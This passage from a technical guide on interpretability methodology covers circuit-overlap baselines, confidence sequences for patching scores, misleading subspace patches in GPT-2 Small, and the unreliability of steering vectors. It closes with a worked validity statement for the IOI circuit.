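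Whether the overlap between groups of connections exceeds chance also depends on the baseline. The overlap was close to the stricter baseline, which favours high-scoring groups (p = 0.32 for proofs both models got right), but higher than a baseline that draws all groups equally often (p = 0.04). When Sheng and Fu compared the dense model with models that had other proportions of zero weights, the overlap was above the stricter baseline, for example 0.326 against 0.186 for the half-sparse model. They therefore did not show that dense and sparse models never share connections.

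A high overlap can be unremarkable too. Circuits from two extractions on the same 75%-sparse model overlapped by about 0.8, but random selection would have given about 0.76 because there were so few candidates.

These results come from one family of artificial tasks, and the main comparison used only 16 matched cases per column. They are still enough to show that a tie-breaking rule can create most of an apparent similarity. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers on extracted circuits report:

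- which graph they extracted, with what rule and threshold
- how they scored components and broke ties
- whether the parts of a head that determine where it attends count as one component or two
- whether the claim concerns heads or connections
- the random baseline and any control experiments

### Why repeated checking invalidates an ordinary interval

A score measured on a sample of prompts differs by chance from the score over all the prompts the claim covers. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives ways to bound this error for any score between 0 and 1. The simplest applies when the researchers choose the number of tests n in advance and draw the tests independently. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample mean is then within

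ε = √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true mean. For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05. To get a half-width of ε = 0.05, solve for n:

n = log(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8

The researchers therefore need 738 tests. Halving the half-width to 0.025 takes four times as many, 2,952.

This guarantee doesn't hold if researchers check the result after 100 tests, again after 500, and stop when it looks good. Each time they check, a 95% interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value. Ten independent checks would have up to a 40% chance of at least one miss. Checks on a growing sample reuse earlier data, so the real chance is lower, but it still rises with the number of checks. Someone who stops at the first favourable interval is more likely to stop on one of the misses.

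A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval after every test. With 95% confidence, all the intervals contain the true value at once, however long the experiment runs, so researchers can check the results whenever they like and stop for any reason.

One way to build such a sequence is to divide the 5% chance of error, δ, among all possible sample sizes. Asiaee allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) after n tests, and these allowances add up to δ. This widens the interval, so a half-width of 0.05 takes 4,172 tests instead of 738.

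A second method can reduce the number of samples needed by using the variation in the scores. For each possible value of the true mean, it simulates a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method excludes a value if the gambler betting against it reaches 20 units. When scores vary little, it excludes wrong values after fewer samples.

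Asiaee checked the guarantee by simulating 500 experiments, inspecting the interval after every ten tests and stopping each experiment as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of the experiments, and the wider intervals contained it in all 500.

### Asiaee's intervals for IOI

Asiaee applied both kinds of sequence to patching recovery on IOI, for five circuits in GPT-2 Small. After 2,000 tests, the half-width was about 0.070 with the simple sequence and 0.005 with the betting method. The table shows how many tests each method needed to establish that average recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95. A dash means 2,000 tests were not enough.

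| | 3 heads | 7 heads | 9 heads | 11 heads | 13 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average recovery | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Tests for at least 0.90, betting | 110 | 118 | 104 | 104 | 102 |
| Tests for at least 0.90, simple | – | – | 1,973 | 1,954 | 1,875 |
| Tests for at least 0.95, betting | 840 | 1,545 | 413 | 369 | 357 |

High average recovery is therefore well established for all five, but the separate intervals do not show that 13 heads do better than three, because the intervals overlap and the two averages differ by only 0.008. Asiaee recommends running both circuits on the same prompts and putting an interval around the difference, which usually varies less than either score. One such comparison in the digit network gave a difference of −0.033. The simple interval, with a half-width of 0.067, included zero, so it did not show which method was better. The betting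 interval had a half-width of 0.016, which was narrow enough to exclude zero.

Testing many components and reporting the best one creates another problem, because some will look good by chance. The easiest correction is to divide δ by the number of components. For GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, the fixed-sample formula then requires 1,732 tests per head for a half-width of 0.05, instead of 738.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. A plain average would then overstate the failure rate, so Asiaee gives less weight to the oversampled interventions, which keeps the target quantity the same. In the main comparison, however, ordinary random sampling needed the fewest tests at the median, both to show that one reduced network was unfaithful and to show that another was faithful.

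Under Asiaee's checklist, researchers should state the input distribution, the intervention distribution and the score, and report a confidence sequence with the average. If they sampled likely failures more heavily, they should say by how much and confirm that they reweighted the results. If they searched many components, they should correct for the search or say that the intervals are too optimistic.

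### What the interval leaves out

An interval covers only the sampling error for the stated inputs and interventions. If the prompts come from 15 templates, more prompts will narrow the interval for those templates, but the result may still differ on a sixteenth template. The interval also doesn't account for using another replacement value, metric or model. Asiaee also notes that an interval can't show whether the chosen metric captures the mechanism of interest.

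These other sources of error can be much larger than the interval. The half-width of the betting interval on IOI was half a percentage point, but ablating connections instead of whole outputs moved the IOI circuit's score from below 100% to well above it. Running more prompts would not have reduced that difference, so a team that already has a narrow interval will usually learn more by testing a second template set, replacement value or metric.

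## Extra conditions for patching a single direction

An attention head or MLP layer can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers often patch only part of its activation. That part is a subspace, a set of directions in the space of possible activations, or in the simplest case a single direction. Patching a direction can change a model's answer even if the model never uses that direction, so claims based on this kind of patching need extra conditions.

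### What the patch does and why people trust it

A direction v is a list of as many numbers as the activation has, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the activation's projection on v, written v·a, which measures how far the activation extends along v. To patch from a source prompt into a base prompt, the experimenter gives the base activation the source's projection:

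a_patched = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base) v

Everything at right angles to v keeps its value from the base prompt.

Suppose GPT-2 Small encodes the order of the two names in an IOI sentence along the direction v. Patching v from a prompt with the opposite order would overwrite that information, and the Name Mover Heads would then copy the wrong name. Researchers who see this tend to conclude that v stores the name order.

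But the patch succeeds if the two prompts have different projections on v and moving along v affects the output. A direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts of the activation. The risk is greatest when researchers search for a direction that works. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the best-known method, trains v until patching along it produces the answer that the researchers' hypothesis predicts.

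### The illusion in a three-unit network

Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrate the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

| Unit | Value for input x | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | x | 1 |

The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, all of which comes from unit 3. Unit 1 carries the input, but its weight in the output is zero. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

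We now patch from input 5, with activation (5, 0, 5), into input 1, with activation (1, 0, 1). The misleading direction, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), combines units 1 and 2 equally. The projections onto v are 3.54 for the source and 0.71 for the base. Moving the base activation along v by the difference, 2.83, adds 2 to each of the first two units.

| What is patched | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
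| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2, each in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction combining units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5 |

The last patch has the same effect as patching unit 3, although unit 3 still holds the old input. The patch turns a difference in unit 1, which does not affect the output, into a change in unit 2, which does. This activates a dormant pathway, a route to the output that the network never uses on its own.

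This can easily happen in MLP layers. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. Any direction in that space is the sum of a read part, which affects the layer's output, and an unread part, which does not. Makelov and colleagues test for the illusion by patching along the read part alone. If most of the effect disappears, it depended on the unread part.

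### Name order in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues applied this test to name order on IOI. The S-Inhibition Heads, in layers 7 and 8, signal the order, and the Name Mover Heads, in layer 9 onwards, use that signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it, both at the last token. They tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template not used in training.

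The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference and how often the model then gave the wrong name. A drop of 100% means the two names have equal logits, and a negative value means the correct name's lead grew.

| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name given |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unread part | 0% | 0% |
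| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Copying only the MLP direction removes nearly half of the model's preference, while copying everything in the MLP slightly strengthens it. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its unread part is removed. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect under the same test, although "read" there covers only what the three Name Mover Heads use to decide where to attend. This direction is also supported by the finding that only the S-Inhibition Heads write different amounts to it for the two name orders, as the published circuit predicts.

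The illusion can also occur when patching several directions at once. Patching a trained set of 100 directions in the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% once the researchers separated the read and unread parts so that one could no longer change the other. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones when computing the patch's effect, and found a direction with a larger effect than the original. They therefore expect to find such a direction in any MLP layer between two components that pass information through the residual stream, whatever that MLP has learned.

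### Factual recall and fact editing

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT2-XL with facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it would change the model's answer. For example, patching from "The Colosseum is in" would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches often worked, but the effect disappeared when they used only the read part. Patching the whole MLP activation also had almost no effect.

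This matters for claims about where a model stores facts. ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues, edits a fact by changing the output weights of one MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 by intervening on a single direction. When they removed that direction's unread part, the score for the new answer fell below 0.001, where 1 would mean the model was certain of it. An edit can succeed by opening a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact. This isn't a flaw in the edit, which is supposed to change the model. Hase and colleagues had already observed that ROME works in layers that do not seem to store the fact, and dormant pathways would explain why.

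### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the good direction in the three-unit network also fails the test. The read part of unit 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5.

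This figure depends on leaving the read part at its reduced length. If it is first scaled back to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. Wu, Geiger and colleagues note that the original code does rescale and say that this would make the loss larger, but in this example it makes the loss smaller. Their objection still holds in another form, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the good direction's 1.8. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network, where the output depends on only one combination of the units. GPT-2 Small's MLP layers output 768 numbers, so the test may not have the same weakness there.

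They also consider the IOI effect too small to count as a finding, since the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers. They point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing any answer. That is a fair warning about percentages, but GPT-2 Small starts from a much stronger preference. Its average logit difference on these test prompts is about 3.3, so a 46.7% fall takes the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 27 to 1 down to 6 to 1. Several heads contribute to this task, and a single component with that much influence would normally interest researchers.

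The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, whereas the IOI experiment used new test prompts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues say that a direction trained on one pair only has to return the source prompt's answer and would probably not work for other facts. The experiment shows how easily a patch can succeed on one pair, but it does not show that DAS would give misleading results if researchers trained it on many facts and tested it on new ones.

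The two groups agree on the main IOI measurements. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching the MLP direction changed the answer as intended in 4% of cases, and patching the residual-stream direction did so in 70%. The groups disagree about what a dormant pathway means. Wu, Geiger and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure", a real fact about how the network can respond. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry name order and cancel each other out. They think this unlikely because such exact cancellation should be rare, and because the effect also appears with random weights.

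The random weights are good evidence that the patch would succeed whether or not the MLP had learned anything about names, though they do not prove that this MLP learned nothing. Either way, moving along this direction can weaken the model's preference, but there is little support for the claim that the model uses this direction to track name order.

A patch can be sound even if it produces an unnatural activation. The good patch in the three-unit network produces (1, 0, 5), although units 1 and 3 match on every input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common kinds of intervention, including DAS, move activations away from their natural range. They consider this harmless to many claims if the difference doesn't affect later computation, but potentially harmful if the difference activates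 hidden pathways. In a small network they built, a patch gave the intended answer in one context and an unrelated third answer in another. They recommend reporting any departure that affects later layers and testing the patch in other contexts.

### How training objectives inflate the effect

Dormant pathways are one way for a part of an activation to have a larger effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied such excesses in general. Write Δ for the source activation minus the base activation, and w for how strongly the output responds to each number in the activation. For small changes, the effect of patching along v is approximately

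effect(v) = (w·v)(v·Δ)

For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, the approximate effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

In the three-unit network the formula is exact. Here Δ = (4, 0, 4) and w = (0, 2, 1), so patching everything raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Patching the direction halfway between w and Δ has the largest possible effect. It raises the output by 8.3, to 9.3, although the source input gives only 5. A training objective that rewards larger effects will favour this direction, even though it doesn't represent the input any better than unit 3 does.

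Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They first trained directions at the last layer's output for the final token. Everything that affects the answer passes through this point, so patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this the total effect. They then changed only the training objective and kept the same starting directions:

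- Cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, rewards a higher probability for the source prompt's answer. The resulting direction exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model.
- A squared error aimed at the total effect penalises overshooting as well as falling short. The resulting directions typically ended up within about 3% of the total effect.

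Inside the network, the researchers compared the two kinds of patch at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in the six smallest models. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of these combinations. At 4,300, DAS changed the output although whole-activation patching had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers also patched one other region of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect. When the researchers used the whole activation's effect at each place as the target for the squared error, most of DAS's excess over whole-activation patching disappeared.

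This is strong evidence that the objective causes much of the excess, because the model, the data and the starting directions stayed the same. The measurements inside the network cover only single directions, and they include just four models above a billion parameters, tested on three grammatical tasks. The comparison would also miss information that the model passes on only through three or more regions together.

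Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting the effect of patching each learned direction next to the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, with intervals for both effects and for their ratio. If the direction's effect is larger, researchers should attribute the excess to the direction that training chose. If only the learned direction has an effect, they should not claim that the model uses that place. Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend repeating the patch with the model's later attention weights held at their original values. In one film review, patching a direction at the verb "cherished" produced 86% of the total effect, while patching the whole activation there produced 9%. With the attention weights held fixed, the direction's effect fell to 9%, so nearly all of the excess came from changes in those weights.

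The comparison measures only effect size, so it can't identify the right direction. The misleading direction in the three-unit network passes because it has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The residual-stream direction for name order has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%), although other evidence supports this direction.

### What to state about a direction

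A validity statement should first explain how the researchers found the direction, including the method, what its objective rewards, and which prompts they used for training and testing. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching results partly on these grounds. Its method searches for subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible and does not reward a larger patching effect. The experiments patch these subspaces in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. These choices make the illusion less likely, but researchers still need to measure whether it occurs.

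Researchers should then state the direction's effect and the whole activation's effect, measured at the same place, on the same prompts and with the same metric. They should also state what share of the direction's effect disappears when the unread part is removed, and whether they rescaled the read part. For the MLP direction, this share is (46.7 − 13.5) / 46.7 = 71%. Patching only the unread part would not reveal this share, because that part has no effect on its own. In the residual stream, researchers also have to name the later components they used to determine which part is read. Makelov and colleagues found no part of GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 that goes unread by all later components.

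For the MLP direction, the statement could read:

DAS trained one direction in GPT-2 Small's layer-8 MLP, at the last token, to change the logit difference according to name order. On new names and a new template, patching along this direction between prompts with opposite name orders lowers the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP activation raises it by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output eliminates 71% of the direction's effect. These results show that patching along the direction can weaken the model's preference for the right name, but not that the model stores or uses name order in this MLP.

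## Extra conditions for steering vectors

Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, whereas a patch takes its value from a source prompt. The aim is usually to change the model's behavior, for example to make it more honest or less sycophantic. Many vectors do this on average, but on individual prompts they often have no effect or the opposite effect. An average effect therefore supports a much narrower claim than "this vector makes the model honest".

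### How a steering vector is made and applied

The most studied recipe, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts from questions with two possible answers. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. To build a vector for short-sightedness, the researcher runs the model on this question twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer already filled in and once with the letter of the patient one. Each run produces an activation at the chosen layer, at the position of the letter. The steering vector s is the average difference over N questions:

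s = (1/N) · Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here a⁺ is the activation with the impatient answer and a⁻ is the activation with the patient one. The impatient answer should be (A) in half of the questions and (B) in the other half, because otherwise s would partly represent the answer's letter. To steer a new prompt, the researcher replaces the activation a at the same layer with a + λs, where λ sets the strength and a negative λ steers towards patience.

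With CAA, a strength of 1 shifts an activation by the average gap between the two kinds of answer. Other papers, such as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), first scale the vector to length 1. If the unscaled vector had length 5, the scaled one would need a strength of 5 to produce the same shift. A strength therefore means little unless the report also gives the vector's length.

### What successful steering shows about the model

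If adding a vector makes the model's answers more impatient, the researcher has intervention-level evidence that the vector changes the output. This does not show that the model represents impatience along that vector at layer 13, because quite different vectors may have the same effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a formal argument for this. For a small push, the logits change by approximately λJs, where J lists how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activation. Suppose that another vector n has no effect, so Jn = 0. Then

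J(s + n) = Js + Jn = Js

and s + n steers exactly as s does while pointing in a different direction. No test of the outputs could show which of the two the model uses.

The algebra is right, but language models may not have many such vectors. The paper estimates their number from how activations vary over 200 prompts. Two hundred activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so most of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions would look unused even if the model used them all.

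The paper's experiments covered five traits, such as politeness, in two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 hardly changed the trait scores (by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average), but a vector of length 1 may be much shorter than s. When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added vector as long as s, it moved the Qwen model's next-word logits about as far as steering had (distances of 40.9 and 43.7 for formality). Because the output changed, the experiments show at most that different vectors can produce similar trait scores.

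A direction can also be good for detecting a concept but poor for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on lists of 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Difference vectors like CAA's and directions from trained probes detected concepts in text equally well (both scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For steering, the difference vectors scored 0.239 and the probe directions 0.098, on a scale from 0 to 2. The high detection scores are also weak evidence about the model, because a classifier that only counted the words in the text scored 0.914.

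### The first large test

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure how much steering varies between examples, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions on topics such as political views, personality, truthfulness and willingness to accept new goals. For each dataset, they trained a CAA vector on 40% of the questions, tested it on 50%, and used the remaining 10% to choose settings. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at layer 21, adding the vector only at the last token.

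Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the other answer, measured at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. If the logit difference rises steadily from −2 to 1 over that range, the slope is 3/3 = 1. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several nearly half of them were negative. In some datasets, including one about short-sighted choices, the examples formed two clusters, so an average would describe neither cluster.

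The format of the answers explained part of this. Although Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data, some vectors worked better when the target answer was (B) and others when it was (A). Vectors also tended to work better towards "Yes" than towards "No". Correcting for a model's usual preference for one letter doesn't help, because a model can choose (A) more often without steering and still move further when a vector pushes it towards (B). The format accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

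A new search on the least steerable datasets found the same best layer for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer probably doesn't explain their low steerability. The two models also ranked the datasets similarly (a correlation of 0.77), which suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour, or on the questions about it, than on the model.

The researchers then changed the instructions in the prompt. For the dataset on whether the model believes that humans are watching it, one new prompt told the model that humans were watching. Vectors trained with the ordinary instructions usually still worked, and the correlation between a dataset's steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. These are rank correlations, so they would equal 1 even if every effect had halved. Steerability did fall on average, particularly for Qwen. Vectors also transferred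 somewhat less well between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently on them. This relationship was weak, but it is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model toward behaviour it doesn't already show.

### Different training prompts, similar averages

Better training prompts might have fixed these problems. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (May 2025), on 36 datasets of the same kind, using only Llama-2-7B-Chat. They built seven vectors per dataset by filling in the answer, adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, adding five worked examples, or combining these. They built each vector from 250 training examples and tested it on 500 others.

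Vectors trained on the same examples with different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. Yet all seven types pushed the answers the intended way on average, and none was clearly the best. The answers moved the wrong way on about a third of all examples, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Braun's master's thesis, which appeared online in February 2026, covers the same experiments in more detail and is not an independent replication. The share of wrong-way examples ranged from 29% to 43% across prompt types. The seven types performed alike only on average. Datasets that one type steered well were usually steered well by the others, but agreement on individual examples was much weaker, and for some pairs of types it was negative. Two vectors with the same average effect may therefore not be interchangeable on a given prompt.

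A stable vector is not necessarily reliable. When Braun used instructions and left the answer blank, ten pairs of examples gave nearly the same vector as 500 pairs for most datasets (cosine similarity above 0.95), but these vectors steered no more reliably than the others.

Tan and colleagues also counted wrong-way examples by negative slope, whereas Braun and colleagues counted examples whose logit difference fell at strength 1. Suppose the logit difference is −2 at strength −1, 0 without steering, and −0.5 at strength 1. The slope is 0.75, so Tan and colleagues would count a success, although adding the vector made the target answer less likely.

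Papers soon cite such figures without their conditions. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites Tan and colleagues for shifts in the wrong direction on "30–50% of inputs", which is far too high for the dataset where the share was 3%.

### Signs that a vector will fail

Braun and colleagues found two signs that researchers can check on the training examples before they steer anything. One is how well the individual differences a⁺ − a⁻ agree in direction with their average, s. Take two imaginary datasets with two examples each:

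| Differences | Average, s | Cosine similarity with s | Length of a difference ÷ length of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 | 3.16 |

In the second dataset, most of each difference cancels out in the average, so adding s reproduces little of what separates the two answers in either example. Real datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer wrong-way examples. The ratio in the last column was near 2 for the most steerable datasets in Braun's thesis and above 4 for the least steerable. When all the differences have the same length, this ratio equals 1 divided by the average cosine similarity, so it adds little independent evidence.

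The other sign is overlap. The researcher projects all the activations onto the line through the two averages and divides the distance between the averages by the spread around them:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ⁺² + σ⁻²) / 2)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's projections. A low d′ means the two groups overlap, and datasets with a low d′ steered poorly.

These are correlations from one model and one question format. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the separation of positive and negative activations and how strongly the steered outputs showed the trait. Unlike d′, its measure of separation wasn't divided by the spread, so both results may be right. Still, a team should test d′ on a new task before relying on it.

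Whether steering works can also depend on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and recorded how often the right word already ranked first. The highest rate at any layer predicted how well a concept could be steered, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 groups of concepts in each of five models. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, steering worked at late layers but had no effect at the middle layer, a common default, even though a small trained network could often recover the answer from the activations there.

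Billa's method covers only single-token answers. A vector added near the output may do little more than raise the target word's logit. If so, its success is poor evidence that the layer represents the concept. The sign of the effect can also depend on the layer. On three of the four tasks in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, the CAA vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers.

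### How the score changes the verdict

Tan et al. and Braun et al. scored only the logits of the two answer options. A vector could raise the logit of the right letter without changing the model's free-text answers, or while making its writing worse. Tan et al. defend their choice by citing earlier work in which logit and free-text results generally agreed, and by noting that free text is hard to score objectively.

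*AxBench* scores free text. A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency), or 0 if any rating is 0

A response that is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores 2 for fluency, 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction. Its overall score is 0, although it would look like a complete success if we measured only the target behaviour.

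For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths on five instructions and tested it on five others. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, nearly four times the score of the difference vectors. Increasing the strength always made the models follow instructions less well. At the earlier layers, the concept rating rose and then fell as strength increased, so a vector that fails at one strength may work at a lower one.

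Benchmark results also depend on conditions. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues ranked sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many separate features, below difference vectors. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled sparse autoencoder features using the tags on forum posts and tuned the steering strength for each feature. The features then came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, though prompting remained ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen describe *AxBench* as using one strength for all features, but Wu, Arora and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, so the new labels probably matter more than the tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only features that had passed a test of likely steering ability, so their result applies to well-chosen features, not average ones.

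Neither kind of score covers the effect of steering on prompts unrelated to the target. Billa measured this effect with the KL divergence between steered and unsteered outputs on 50 such prompts. Side effects can include emergent misalignment, as the title of *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) indicates. This is harmful behaviour that spreads well beyond the area that was trained or steered.

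### What a random vector can rule out

Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a model. To test whether a steering vector's direction matters, researchers also add random vectors of the same length, at the same layer, tokens and strengths.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) tested random vectors on GPT-2-XL. A random vector with the same norm as the anger-minus-calm steering vector at strength 1 did not noticeably change the kind of text the model wrote, but one matched to the steering vector at strength 10 did. A control at low strength therefore does not support a result at high strength.

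Controls may not carry over between models either. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on five of the six models tested, but it did affect the sixth.

Random vectors don't reveal whether s partly encodes "(B)" or "Yes". For that, researchers have to split the results by answer format.

### A report for one vector

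The report below describes the steering vector for short-sighted choices from Braun's thesis. The model, layer and sample sizes come from the thesis, but the results are invented to show what a full report would contain.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Extraction data | 250 two-choice questions about immediate and delayed rewards, with the answer letter filled in and the impatient answer equally often (A) and (B) |
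| Model and place | Llama-2-7B-Chat, residual stream after layer 13, last token only |
| Vector | Mean difference, not rescaled; average cosine similarity with the individual differences 0.3 |
| Strengths | −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5; results below are for strength 1 unless stated |
| Average effect | Logit difference rises by 0.8 on 500 new questions |
| Distribution | Lower quartile −0.1, median 0.7, upper quartile 1.6 |
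| Moved the wrong way | 28% overall; 44% when the impatient answer is (A), 12% when it is (B) |
| Random vectors | 20 of the same length; average effects between −0.2 and 0.2 at strength 1, and between −0.3 and 0.3 at strength 1.5 |
| Free text | On 100 open questions, the rating for impatience goes from 0.4 to 0.5 out of 2 |
| Side effects | On the same questions, instruction-following falls from 1.8 to 1.5 and fluency from 1.9 to 1.8; KL on 50 unrelated prompts averages 0.03 |
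| Not tested | Other system prompts, languages other than English, long conversations, prompts that already ask for patience |

A team with these results could write:

On two-choice questions about rewards, adding this vector at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, at strength 1, raises the logit difference in favour of the impatient answer by 0.8 on average, but lowers it on 28% of the questions. The vector works much more reliably when the impatient answer is (B). It hardly changes how impatient the model's written answers are, and it makes the model worse at following instructions.

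## A complete validity statement for one circuit, and how a second team checks it

Researchers have tested the IOI circuit so often that a validity statement for it can be nearly complete. We compiled the one below from results published in several papers. Most entries come from Wang and colleagues. The spread between prompts was measured by Miller and colleagues, the results on new prompts and repeated names come from Nainani and colleagues, and the result on the model's errors comes from Zhang and colleagues.

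| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small |
| Behaviour | At the end of a two-name sentence, the name that occurred once gets a higher logit than the name that occurred twice. Whether the model outputs a name at all is a separate question |
| Inputs | 15 templates in both name orders, with 100 English first names, and places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every filler is one token long |
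| Filters | None. The prompts include those that the model gets wrong |
| Components | 26 attention heads, each at listed token positions. MLP layers stay intact |
| Ablation | In a clean run, the mean over three-name prompts from the same template, at the same position, replaces the whole output of every other head |
| Metric and averaging | The circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's |
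| Result | 3.10 out of 3.56, or 87%, with no confidence interval |
| Spread | The middle half of the prompts covers up to 50 percentage points |
| Variants passed | 200 new prompts of the same kind (90%) |
| Variants failed | Prompts that repeat the recipient's name; prompts that the model gets wrong; the hardest completeness test |
| Untested | Natural text; the effect of ablating these heads on other tasks; separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small |
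| Permitted wording | "On these prompts, 26 heads preserve 87% of GPT-2 Small's average preference for the right name when template means replace the other heads' outputs" |
| What would refute it | For the number: a large new sample, tested in the same way, with a score well away from 87%. For the heads' roles: Name Mover Heads that don't copy names, or S-Inhibition Heads whose signals don't redirect them |

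The permitted wording claims only an effect on the tested prompts, which is as much as Joshi and colleagues accept from an ablation.

The last row has two parts because the 87% and the explanation of what the heads do are separate claims. A second team could reproduce the number exactly and still find that the explanation is wrong.

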